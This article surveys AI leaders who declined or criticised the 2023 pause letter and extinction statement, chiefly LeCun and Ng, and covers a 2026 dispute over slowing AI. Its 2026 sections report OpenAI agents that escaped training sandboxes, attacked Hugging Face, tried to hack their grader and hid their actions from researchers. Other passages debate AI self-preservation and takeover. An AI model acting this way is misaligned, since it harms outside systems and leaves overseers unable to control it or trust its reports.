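# AI leaders who declined or criticized the 2023 pause letter and extinction statement

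## The two 2023 documents, who signed them, and the renewed dispute of 2026

In the spring of 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, two nonprofits published appeals about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). In March the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, released the pause letter, an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety released the extinction statement, a single sentence that ranks the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Tens of thousands of people have signed the letter. The statement has fewer signatories, but they include the heads of several companies building the technology.

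Four of the best-known people in the industry signed neither the pause letter nor the extinction statement. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks the danger is imaginary and opposes regulating research. Andrew Ng, who helped launch the research group Google Brain and later founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, argued that a pause would be harmful and that the fear of AI benefits large companies. The other two were the chief executives Sundar Pichai of Google and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. Their positions became relevant again in the autumn of 2026, when some people who had rejected a pause in 2023 came out in favour of slowing AI down.

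### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, calls on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month, is a large language model, an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange this quickly.

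The pause letter called for a pause because of an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, including their builders, can understand, predict or reliably control. It argued that decisions of this size should not rest with "unelected tech leaders". It also cited OpenAI's own statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and said that point had come.

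The pause letter called for much more than the six-month pause that most retellings mention, so someone could agree with half of its proposals and still decline to sign. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, checked by outside auditors and strict enough to make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on AI output, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

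Future of Life Institute staff wrote the letter after consulting the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits, according to the institute's reply to critics, *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (31 March 2023). The FAQs say that only the very few developers able to train something beyond GPT-4 would have to stop, while general research and the use of products already on the market could continue. The staff suggested defining "more powerful than GPT-4" by a threshold for the amount of computation in a training run, but they named no figure. They also acknowledged that the safety work they had in mind would take longer than six months.

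The institute believed that the laboratories would themselves like a pause and kept going only because they feared their rivals. This is a collective action problem, because a laboratory that holds back alone loses out even though all would gain by holding back together. The institute hoped that a public commitment by every laboratory would ease the competitive pressure.

Fortune (2023) reported that the pause letter had more than 1,100 signatures on 29 March. The Future of Life Institute counted 27,565 on 5 May 2023 and showed 31,810 on its web page in August 2026, so close to nine in ten of the names arrived in the first six weeks or so. The letter leaked before its planned release, and in the first days pranksters added people who had never signed. The institute then tightened its checks and vouched for the names at the top of the list.

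### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety published its 22-word *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. Its signatories agree that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It does not call for a pause, a law or any other specific step.

The center left those out on purpose. Meyer (2023) reported in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* that its director, Dan Hendrycks, thought a longer text would bury the message and that "people might object to small details". Meyer was more critical, arguing that the lack of detail let company leaders advertise the power of their technology without limiting their own future options. That seems fair to the executives, since signing committed them to nothing, but it explains less about the many academics on the list, who had no product to advertise.

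About 350 people had signed the extinction statement when it was published, according to *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026), a biography of Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis. By October 2024, the Center for AI Safety's web page displayed about 690 names, with a button to show more. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the center confirmed each signatory by email or personal contact, so false names were less of a problem than they had been for the pause letter.

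### Who signed what

The table compares the two organisations' published lists. For the pause letter, it uses the institute's list of its most prominent signatories, where any of these people would surely have appeared had they signed.

| Name | Position in spring 2023 | Pause letter | Extinction statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Professor, University of Montreal | Signed | Signed |
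| Stuart Russell | Professor, University of California, Berkeley | Signed | Signed |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive, OpenAI | No | Signed |
| Demis Hassabis | Chief executive, Google DeepMind | No | Signed |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Emeritus professor, University of Toronto; left Google that spring | No | Signed |
| Bill Gates | Co-founder of Microsoft | No | Signed |
| Yann LeCun | Chief AI scientist, Meta | No | No |
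| Andrew Ng | Founder, DeepLearning.AI | No | No |
| Sundar Pichai | Chief executive, Google | No | No |
| Satya Nadella | Chief executive, Microsoft | No | No |

Altman and Hassabis objected to the pause as a plan, an objection that did not apply to the extinction statement because it proposed no plan. At an event in April 2023, Altman said the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). In remarks that Gizmodo quoted, he said he favoured caution but did not think the letter was the best way to get it. Hassabis told Mallaby that a six-month pause would not help because only the signatories would stop, China would have to join and nobody was there to monitor it. He signed the extinction statement to counter the idea, which he associated with LeCun, that there was no risk at all.

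Hassabis also argued that a moratorium could make matters worse, because chips would keep improving while training stood still, and far more people could afford to build dangerous systems when it ended. But he illustrated this with a ten-year halt, and the letter's signatories had asked for six months. Altman disclosed at the same April event that OpenAI was not training a successor to GPT-4, so for the moment his company was not doing the main thing the signatories wanted it to stop.

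The list of signatories does not support Mallaby's further claim that only Meta and the partisans of open-weight models (models whose internal parameters anyone can download) were missing from the statement. Versions of this claim are common. Pichai and Nadella did not sign either, although senior colleagues of both men did. The signatories from Google included James Manyika, a senior vice-president, and Hassabis, whose laboratory belongs to the company. Those from Microsoft included Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Eric Horvitz, the chief scientific officer. By October 2024, the Center for AI Safety also listed two Meta employees, a research scientist and a director of marketing science. Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI had helped create the openly released image generator Stable Diffusion, signed both documents.

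### What a missing signature can show

A non-signer is someone whose name is on neither document, whether or not they objected to either one. Some people don't sign an appeal because they disagree with it. Others were never asked, dislike one clause, or would be speaking for their employer as well as themselves. Readers can't determine the reason from the list of signatures alone, but other evidence sometimes shows it.

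Public criticism is the clearest evidence of who opposed the documents. LeCun and Ng criticized the letter in an April 2023 YouTube discussion titled "Why the 6-Month AI Pause Is a Bad Idea". But opposing one document did not always mean rejecting the other. Gates opposed the pause that same month, according to ETCentric's *Mixed Reactions to 'Pause' on AI Models Larger than GPT-4* (2023), and then signed the statement. Elon Musk signed the letter, but his name is not on the center's list of signatories to the statement.

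A refusal to sign is also informative when the person gives reasons. The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky declined to sign the pause letter because he thought it far too weak, not because he was unconcerned about AI. Mallaby recounts that Yudkowsky wanted governments to ban frontier development outright and to use force if necessary to uphold the ban.

The silence of someone inside a large company is poor evidence of what that person thinks. Hinton did not sign the letter, and he held back from criticising any company while he worked at Google. Within weeks of leaving, he was among the most prominent people warning about AI, and his name now comes first on the statement. His case does not show that other silent people were secretly worried. Silence is even weaker evidence for a chief executive, whose every signature reads as company policy. The absence of Pichai's and Nadella's names therefore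 shows only that they did not sign. Their colleagues' signatures do not settle what the two men think either, since a company can let its senior staff sign as individuals while its head stays out.

Signing also did not always mean full agreement. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged that not all its signatories fully agreed with it. The security expert Bruce Schneier, who signed the extinction statement, later explained on his blog that he had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war rather than on the word "extinction".

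### The dispute of 2026

The argument returned in 2026 with some of the same people in new positions. It began in July, when AI agents from OpenAI (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had declined to sign the pause letter but signed the extinction statement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. He worries that a more capable swarm with the same disposition could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. That forecast is his own extrapolation from the incident.

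On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and left the industry. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He said their safety work was inadequate to the pressure around it, but he did not call it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He also said that researchers who see the hazard carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. The Future of Life Institute had described the same collective action problem in 2023.

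Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend), answered that Coxon was right. His personal estimate was a more than 10 percent chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, noted that Hubinger considered the risk from current systems low. Hubinger's concern predated the 2026 dispute, as he had signed the extinction statement in 2023. Paul Christiano, another well-known safety researcher, had also signed it and now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s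 human extinction warning*.

Amodei published his essay on 12 September. It contains the 2026 slowdown proposal, which has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
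3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei does not propose to halt training, and he still thinks that a pause "made little sense" in 2023. He asks what anyone would have done with the extra time. He argues that models then were too weak to deceive or to act coherently in the world, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. His second reason for his change of view is that AI now speeds up the building of its own successors.

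Amodei's proposal addresses some of Hassabis's objections to the pause letter better than others. It answers the question of who would do the monitoring by placing evaluators inside the companies. It leaves the problem of China mostly unchanged, and Amodei concedes that some of his steps may be much harder to achieve than others.

Altman backed the plan. He wrote that progress would remain rapid, "but it should be slower than it otherwise could be", and accepted that safety measures have significant costs. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) quotes him as adding, "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness." OpenAI also agreed to bring in outside evaluators. Hassabis called the direction correct, and Musk said that Amodei was right. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, however, held that each company should set its own pace.

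Some critics did not want AI development to go faster. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race makes the dangers worse. But he observed that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he asked whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

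## Yann LeCun: the danger is imagined and research should not be regulated

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems. In the spring of 2023 he was chief AI scientist and a vice-president at Meta. Soon after the pause letter came out, he wrote on Twitter, "Nope. I did not sign this letter. I disagree with its premise." He later deleted the post, according to *Musk, Wozniak Support Pausing the Training of ‘Powerful’ AI* (Yao, 2023). He continued to oppose the pause, and on 7 April he and Andrew Ng argued against it in an online conversation.

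### Products and research

LeCun told Ng that the call to delay research looked like "a new wave of obscurantism". He wanted governments to regulate AI products, as they do drugs, cars and aircraft, but not research, because engineers also learn to make a technology safer through research. If a product did real harm in a small trial, he said, its maker should withdraw it. He pointed out that the first cars had poor brakes and no seat belts, and that safety improved step by step.

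This argument applies poorly to the pause letter. LeCun described GPT-4 as product development by a company that no longer published how its systems worked. The letter's signatories wanted to halt only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, so by LeCun's description, most of what they wanted to stop was product development.

Timing is also a problem. Regulating products works well when the harm appears after release and people can recover from it. But *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reported that AI agents have escaped from sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) that OpenAI used for training, and rules for released products would not have covered those escapes. LeCun could answer that the damage from the Hugging Face break-in was small and that engineers can learn from it, which is how he expects safety to improve. People who fear extinction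 think one such failure may be too large to learn from.

### The seat belt before the car

LeCun also thought the worry was premature. He told Ng that language models had an "extremely superficial" understanding of the world because they learned almost entirely from text, and that people mistook their fluency for intelligence. He said they could not really plan. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, yet fully self-driving cars did not exist. No robot could clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher, as any ten-year-old can.

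He gave a figure to show how differently these systems learn. A language model trains on about a trillion words, he said, which would take a person some 22,000 years to read at eight hours a day. The sum is right. At 250 words a minute, an ordinary pace for an adult, eight hours of reading covers 120,000 words:

1,000,000,000,000 ÷ 120,000 ≈ 8.3 million days ≈ 22,800 years

Someone who kept this up for 20 years would get through about 880 million words, less than a thousandth of the total. So language models need far more text than people do to become fluent, and LeCun was right that they do not learn as children do. But the figure doesn't show how capable a model can become. A computer can process a trillion words in weeks or months, so needing more text matters only if the text or the computing power runs out. The comparison also leaves out everything people learn by looking and touching.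 LeCun has since made that point, estimating that a young child takes in far more data through the eyes than a language model gets from text.

He therefore concluded that it was too early to work on the safety of human-level AI. He asked how you can design seat belts for a car that does not exist. Yet he also said there was "no question" that machines would match or surpass people in every domain within the next few decades, so his disagreement with Bengio was partly about when to start. Bengio told Rudyard Griffiths, who interviewed both men that June, that he would worry even if such machines were 20 years away, because societies act slowly. He gave climate change as an example. The history of the car supports Bengio, since manufacturers sold cars for decades before seat belts became standard, and many people died in the meantime.

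### Whether a machine would want power

LeCun's best-known argument is that machines would have no wish to take over. He made it in 2019 with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador in a Scientific American article, "Don't Fear the Terminator". He told Ng that dominating others requires a motivation to dominate, which people have because they are a social species. Speaking to Griffiths, he contrasted baboons and chimpanzees, which live in hierarchies, with orangutans, which he said do not want to dominate anybody. He added that the smartest people are not generally the ones who want to lead. In his view, designers could therefore build machines that were smarter than people but still submissive. Digital Trends' *AI pioneer says fears of existential threat are overblown* quotes him calling the idea of an AI takeover "a projection of human nature on machines".

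The usual reply is that a system could seek power without any such drive. A system pursuing almost any goal will do better if it keeps running, has resources and can stop people from interfering, so it may seek power as a means to that goal. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. Stuart Russell often uses the example of a robot whose job is to fetch coffee. The robot cannot fetch the coffee if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that even though it has no fear of death.

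Bengio told Griffiths that self-preservation is a useful subgoal for almost any goal. To survive, he said, an agent has reason to control its environment, including people, whom it may need to please or fool. Hinton made a similar case in September 2026, in remarks that Ma reported. He imagined an AI asked to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might decide to get rid of people, while a really smart one would understand that people wanted less carbon dioxide to live better. But Hinton thought that a system much smarter than people would often take control anyway, "because that's the way to get stuff done".

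This is a good answer to the argument from evolution, since an orangutan with no interest in rank still needs food and will resist a threat to its life. It is a weaker reason to expect a takeover, because a system with a short, narrow task may have little to gain from power, and a system that tries to seize power may fail. LeCun's claim that designers can build obedience into a machine's objectives is a better defence than the orangutan comparison, but it depends on whether they know how to do so.

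LeCun told Ng it was very unlikely that people could be smart enough to build a superintelligent machine and not smart enough to give it good objectives. But building a machine and giving it good objectives are different skills. Engineers shape a language model through examples and rewards, and they cannot simply look inside afterwards to check what it is aiming at. Bengio said that what people write down rarely matches what they intend, a problem that both economists and AI researchers have studied. Anthropic builds some of the most capable models in the world, yet Evan Hubinger admitted in 2026 that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which is awkward for LeCun's argument. LeCun told Griffiths that he had a potential solution, but added that nobody had built it, "so we don't know if it works".

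### The printing press

LeCun also reminded Ng that people had resisted the printing press. The Catholic Church said it would destroy society, and LeCun thought it did, because printing led to Protestantism and a couple of centuries of religious wars. Printing also spread science, the Enlightenment and democracy. He said the Ottoman Empire stopped the press and became an intellectual backwater, although historians dispute how far any Ottoman ban went. He expected AI to amplify human intelligence and perhaps bring a new renaissance.

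The story is a fair warning against banning a technology because it upsets the existing order, but a printing press cannot act on its own. Bengio told Griffiths that all earlier technologies were "by construction, subservient to humanity", and that machines able to think for themselves would be different. LeCun also gave Griffiths a counterexample to his own account of history. He said that people in the 1950s seriously considered nuclear-powered cars and rockets, then dropped the idea because it was too dangerous.

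### The extinction statement and the Munk Debate

The signatories of the extinction statement did not ask anyone to stop research, so LeCun's main complaint about the pause letter did not apply, but he still dismissed the worry behind the statement. On the day it appeared, he wrote on Twitter that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks, largely because it did not exist yet. He thought discussing its safety was premature before anyone had a basic design for even dog-level AI. Two weeks later, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reported that LeCun considered the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous".

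On 22 June 2023 LeCun defended this view in Toronto at the Munk Debate, a public debate with an audience vote. The motion was that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio argued for it with Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute. LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it. Mitchell thought superhuman AI was too remote to worry about, whereas LeCun expected it to arrive and engineers to make it safe.

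In his interview with Griffiths before the debate, LeCun compared making AI safe to making jet engines reliable, and said that demanding safe AI in 2023 was like demanding safe turbojets in 1930. He said human-level AI would not emerge suddenly. Engineers would begin with systems much less intelligent than people and run them in a sandbox, where they could switch them off. He said that if they could not make AI safe, "we're just not going to build it". He was also not worried about criminals and terrorists, because he believed good people were more numerous and better funded and so would have more powerful AI.

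That last point assumes the stronger side can defend itself, which may not be true of every attack. A released pathogen, for instance, is much harder to stop than to spread. LeCun's confidence that nobody would build an unsafe system also leaves out the fear of rivals. The Future of Life Institute and Jacob Coxon both saw that fear as the reason laboratories keep going, and makers of nuclear-powered cars were not under the same pressure.

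LeCun called the risk "negligible" during the debate, while Tegmark said his side was only arguing that it was not zero. Bengio observed that LeCun kept proposing solutions to the safety problem, which meant "there is a problem that needs to be fixed". *Munk Debate on AI*, an online commentary that quotes the exchange, describes LeCun as an advocate of a different approach to safety rather than an opponent of it. That seems right, since LeCun assumed that engineers would do the safety work and concluded that the risk was small. Bengio feared that they would not do enough unless people took the risk seriously first.

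About two-thirds of the audience supported the motion before the debate. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports a swing of three percentage points to LeCun and Mitchell, which made them the winners although most of the audience still disagreed with them. The voting system failed and people voted later by email, so a change in who responded could explain a swing that small.

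### Language models since 2023

Some of LeCun's claims about language models have held up poorly. He said in 2023 that they could not really plan. In January 2025, at the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology* session, he said of AI agents that "nobody knows how to do it". Eighteen months later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents carried out a coordinated attack on Hugging Face. Ma reports Hinton as saying that they worked out how to collaborate and conspired to hide what they had done from researchers. What the agents managed to do matters more for safety than how they did it, though LeCun might say that this was not real planning, which he thinks requires a mental model of the world.

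LeCun has conceded that AI does some things well. At the VivaTech fair in Paris in 2026, he said that language models were superhuman at translation and some coding, though he still saw no path through them to human-level intelligence, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said that current AI only replays the knowledge people have built up, except in mathematics and software development, as 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. Those are large exceptions. AI companies build software, so progress there speeds up the development of the next models, which is one of Dario Amodei's reasons for wanting to slow down. There is at least one other exception. Ma mentions Anthropic's announcement that its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system with properties like those of the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

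LeCun's dishwasher example has held up much better. He pointed out in Seoul that AI can prove theorems and pass professional exams while robots still struggle with chores that a ten-year-old does without training, according to *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

In June 2023, LeCun also told Griffiths that autoregressive language models, which write by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word, would disappear within five years, replaced by more controllable systems. That prediction has until June 2028 to come true, but at the end of 2026 such models still dominate the industry. He had also told Ng that human-level intelligence would take more than bigger models and more data. LeCun can fairly say that scaling alone did not get the models this far, because companies have since added a great deal of training in reasoning and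 tool use.

### SB 1047 and open models

In 2024, LeCun applied his distinction between products and research to SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener. The bill covered AI models whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, guard against theft and make sure it could shut the model down completely. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year. The state's attorney general could have sued developers over catastrophic harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack.

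LeCun opposed the bill because it regulated research and development, and because he thought it would discourage companies from releasing their models openly. Hinton and Bengio supported it. The legislature passed it in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, objecting that it singled out large, expensive models whether or not anyone used them for something risky. LeCun was right that the bill's duties began before there was any product. But the cost threshold was far above what a university could spend on one model, so the bill would have exempted nearly all academic research.

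LeCun's concern for open models grew between 2023 and 2024. In April 2023 an audience member asked if he worried that a few companies would own the most advanced systems. He answered "No", because he expected competition to spread the technology. By March 2024 he was calling the concentration of power through proprietary AI "a much bigger danger than everything else" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). This view suited Meta, which was giving away its Llama models, but LeCun had long advocated open research.

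### AMI Labs and the October 2026 interview

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation* lists him as its executive chairman. The Paris-based company develops world models, AI systems that predict how a physical environment will change in response to an action. *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) identifies its method as the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture. Because too many things could happen next in a video to predict every detail, a system of this type predicts an abstract summary and ignores the details that nobody could foresee. It can then compare the likely results of several actions and choose the one that best serves its objective.

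Such a machine is more like the goal-pursuing system in Bengio's and Hinton's argument than a plain text predictor is. If LeCun succeeds in building one, he will have to show that the objectives he gives it are good enough. He also now has a commercial interest in claiming that language models are a dead end, although he was saying so years before he had a company to promote.

In an interview for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun said he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity and had "zero concerns" about the recent incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face. He called the incidents "totally preventable" and blamed poor oversight and system design. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said, but their sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". He thought many AI laboratories lacked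 a basic understanding of cybersecurity.

LeCun may well be right about the sandboxes, but in 2023 they were one of his reasons for not worrying, and a leading company then failed to build a secure one. Ma reports that OpenAI disclosed further hacks in September 2026, some of which took place after it had added safeguards. Such accidents can keep happening even if they are preventable. Hinton is worried about agents that do exactly what people ask, but by means that nobody wanted. He told his interviewer that the main concern of today's systems is "to achieve whatever goal you give them".

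LeCun spent much of the Fortune interview on other people's motives. He called effective altruism, a philosophical movement many of whose members work on AI risk, "super toxic" and said its followers in the laboratories suffered from "paranoia". He described Amodei as "completely deluded". These remarks don't answer the argument about power or explain the views of his fellow prizewinners. Bengio told Griffiths that recent advances in AI had changed his mind, and LeCun himself gave a similar explanation for Hinton.

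LeCun's statements about company chiefs are also hard to reconcile. In May 2026, in an interview mostly about predictions of mass job losses, he said not to listen to chief executives because they have a "vested interest" in making their products seem powerful (Fortune, 2026). In October he told Forlini that their talk of extinction was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". If the talk is bad marketing, a wish to sell products does not explain why they continue it.

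In Seoul, eleven days after the interview appeared, he publicly opposed slowing AI development. 박 reports that he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jet aircraft. He still expected progress to be too gradual for a superhuman system to appear suddenly and take control. These views had hardly changed since 2023, but he had become more relaxed about language models. Before the Munk Debate he had called them "intrinsically unsafe" and predicted that engineers would abandon them. In Seoul he said that developers could fine-tune them not to give dangerous answers. Bengio, by contrast, had become more worried. In 2023 he did not think GPT-4 was dangerous by itself, but by September 2026 he was warning that humanity was "losing control" of AI, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer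 Yoshua Bengio* (2026), and he saw autonomous agents as the central threat.

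## Andrew Ng: a pause would do harm and the fear serves large companies

Andrew Ng co-founded Google Brain and the online course company Coursera, and was later chief scientist of the AI group at the Chinese company Baidu. He taught machine learning to Sam Altman at Stanford University, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023). By 2023 he was running DeepLearning.AI and Landing AI, a start-up that helps companies use computer vision.

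Ng opposed the pause letter on 29 March 2023, as soon as it became news. He wrote on Twitter that a six-month moratorium was "a terrible idea" (quoted in Kahn, 2023, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*).

### The case against a pause

Ng thought a pause would deprive people of valuable advances. He saw new uses of AI in education, health care and food, and told LeCun in their April conversation that a model better than GPT-4 would improve all of them. But the loss from six months' delay would probably have been modest. The signatories did not want to stop anyone from using or refining existing models, and GPT-4 was two weeks old when the letter appeared, so developers had barely begun to build on it.

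Ng also thought a pause was unworkable because laboratories and countries were competing too hard to slow down by choice. Laws are the usual remedy for such collective action problems, but he thought it would be even worse if governments forced a pause. He called that "awful innovation policy" for technologies that governments did not understand. He opposed a mandatory pause because he thought slowing AI down was wrong in itself, not because he thought a law would fail. He told LeCun he would rather see more safety research, transparency, auditing and public money for basic research. The pause letter also called for outside audits and public funding, so he agreed with more of it than his first post suggests.

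In *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism* (2023), a letter to readers of his newsletter, Ng added that a six-month pause would do little good on a "decades-long journey toward AGI". He had told LeCun that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any intellectual task a human can, might take 30 or 50 years. Six months is 1 percent of 50 years but 10 percent of five, so this argument depends on his forecast. It also leaves out that the signatories wanted to use the pause to write safety rules that would still apply afterwards.

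In August 2026, Ng still did not think AGI had arrived, according to The AI Wire's *Andrew Ng* (2026). He said AI could not write a PhD thesis or learn to drive in an unfamiliar place with a few minutes' practice. The driving example is stronger, because AI now proves new theorems, which is most of what a mathematics thesis requires.

### Asilomar and the possibility of escape

Some supporters of the pause letter cited a February 1975 meeting at Asilomar, California, as a precedent. Researchers there agreed on safety rules for recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. Ng approved of those rules, although he otherwise shared LeCun's view that governments should leave research alone. He told LeCun that biologists had been working with monkey viruses, and a new disease could have escaped and infected people. He said that governments can make companies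 shut down their servers, but nobody can switch off a pathogen.

Ng saw no realistic risk of AI escaping. An escape would require AGI, which he thought was probably decades away, and the AGI would then have to outsmart billions of people who did not want it to harm them. He thought such an escape would remain implausible for decades and perhaps centuries.

A lesser escape happened three years later, when OpenAI's agents got out of their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face. They did little damage and were not AGI by Ng's definition. The incident does not refute his claim about a machine that overpowers humanity, but it shows that AI can escape without being that powerful. Biologists at Asilomar were also worried about ordinary laboratory accidents.

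Ng's point about servers is sound for a model that runs only in its developer's data centres, but not for the open-weight models he champions. No government can recall a file that thousands of people have copied, and in that respect an open-weight model resembles a pathogen. His point also undermines his claim that a pause is unworkable, because a government that can shut down servers can stop a training run on them.

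The history of Asilomar is some evidence that a pause can work. In July 1974, leading biologists called for a voluntary halt to the riskiest experiments, and researchers kept to it until the meeting seven months later. Recombinant DNA turned out to be safer than many had feared, and regulators soon relaxed the rules. But those biologists were mostly academics with no product to sell, so Ng had good reason to doubt that AI companies would stop voluntarily.

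### The extinction statement and the talk with Hinton

Ng was gentler about the extinction statement. In *Existential Risk?* (2023), another letter in his newsletter, he wrote that he respected signatories such as Bengio and Hinton but struggled to see how AI could pose "any meaningful risk for our extinction". He acknowledged the risks of bias, inaccurate outputs, job losses and concentration of power.

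Ng compared the fear of AI to earlier panics, such as the belief that elevators caused brain fever, using examples from a website that collects misplaced fears of new technology. The website cannot show how often warnings are wrong, because it leaves out the ones that came true, such as those about asbestos and leaded petrol. Ng acknowledged that, unlike the earlier panics, the fear of AI had the support of prominent scientists. He felt an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind and promised to talk to people who were worried.

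One of them was Hinton, who agreed with Ng in June 2023 that AI researchers needed a consensus on the main dangers, like the one climate scientists had reached on global warming, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Geoffrey Hinton Raises Concerns Over Profit-Driven AI Development, Urges Caution*. Hinton said that while researchers disagreed, other people could pick whichever opinion suited their agenda. He and Ng also thought the field had to settle whether language models understand what they say. Hinton believes they do, because predicting the next word from complex interactions between learned features involves more than counting which words occur together.

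The two men agreed on what researchers should discuss, but this did not bring their views on extinction closer. Six months later, Ng reported that he had spoken to many of the leading people who were worried and still saw no plausible path to extinction. AI researchers also have no data comparable to climate scientists' long temperature records, because such a catastrophe has never happened.

### Who gains from the fear

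By the autumn of 2023 Ng was accusing some large technology companies of deliberately spreading fear of extinction because they "would rather not have to try to compete with open source", as he told The Australian Financial Review. Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) also quotes him as calling this fear "a weapon for lobbyists". He was most scornful of proposals to license AI, which he told the Review were a "massively, colossally dumb idea".

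Ng was describing regulatory capture, in which established companies shape rules to suit themselves and keep out rivals. A company that has spent billions of dollars on a model can easily pay for lawyers and auditors, while a group that gives its model away has no sales to cover those costs. The free model also threatens the company's business. Ng was attacking a real proposal, since Altman had asked the US Senate that May for an agency to license the most capable models.

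Hinton answered that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat, which did not fit the idea of a big-tech conspiracy. LeCun sided with Ng but accused Hinton and Bengio only of "inadvertently" helping companies that wanted to ban open research. This version is more plausible, since the scientists could be sincere while companies exploit their warnings. Musk replied that the danger came from supercomputer clusters costing billions of dollars, "not some startup in a garage". Rules limited to such clusters would mainly affect large companies, so whether Ng is right about a rule depends heavily on its details.

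On 6 December 2023 Ng made his argument at a forum on AI risk that Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer hosted with three other senators. In his *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, he said large companies wanted burdensome rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. He added that nonprofits raised money to fight "phantoms they conjured" and that some individuals gained visibility and speaking fees. He accepted that some people raising the alarm were sincere.

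He asked the senators to regulate applications of AI rather than the technology. He wrote that a 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either can go into a dangerous medical device, so it makes sense to regulate the device. He wanted stricter duties for services with many users and more disclosure from large platforms about what their products do. This is close to LeCun's distinction between products and research, and it has the same weakness when a model does harm before its release. The motor comparison also fails for AI agents, which, unlike motors, choose what to do.

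Some signatories of the extinction statement had companies to protect, including Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, but Bengio and Hinton did not. At the same Senate forum, Bengio spoke as a university professor (*Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, 2023). If the fear served large technology companies, more of their heads should have been spreading it. The Obsolete Newsletter, by a freelance journalist, pointed out in December 2024 that most heads of the largest ones dismissed extinction risk or avoided the subject.

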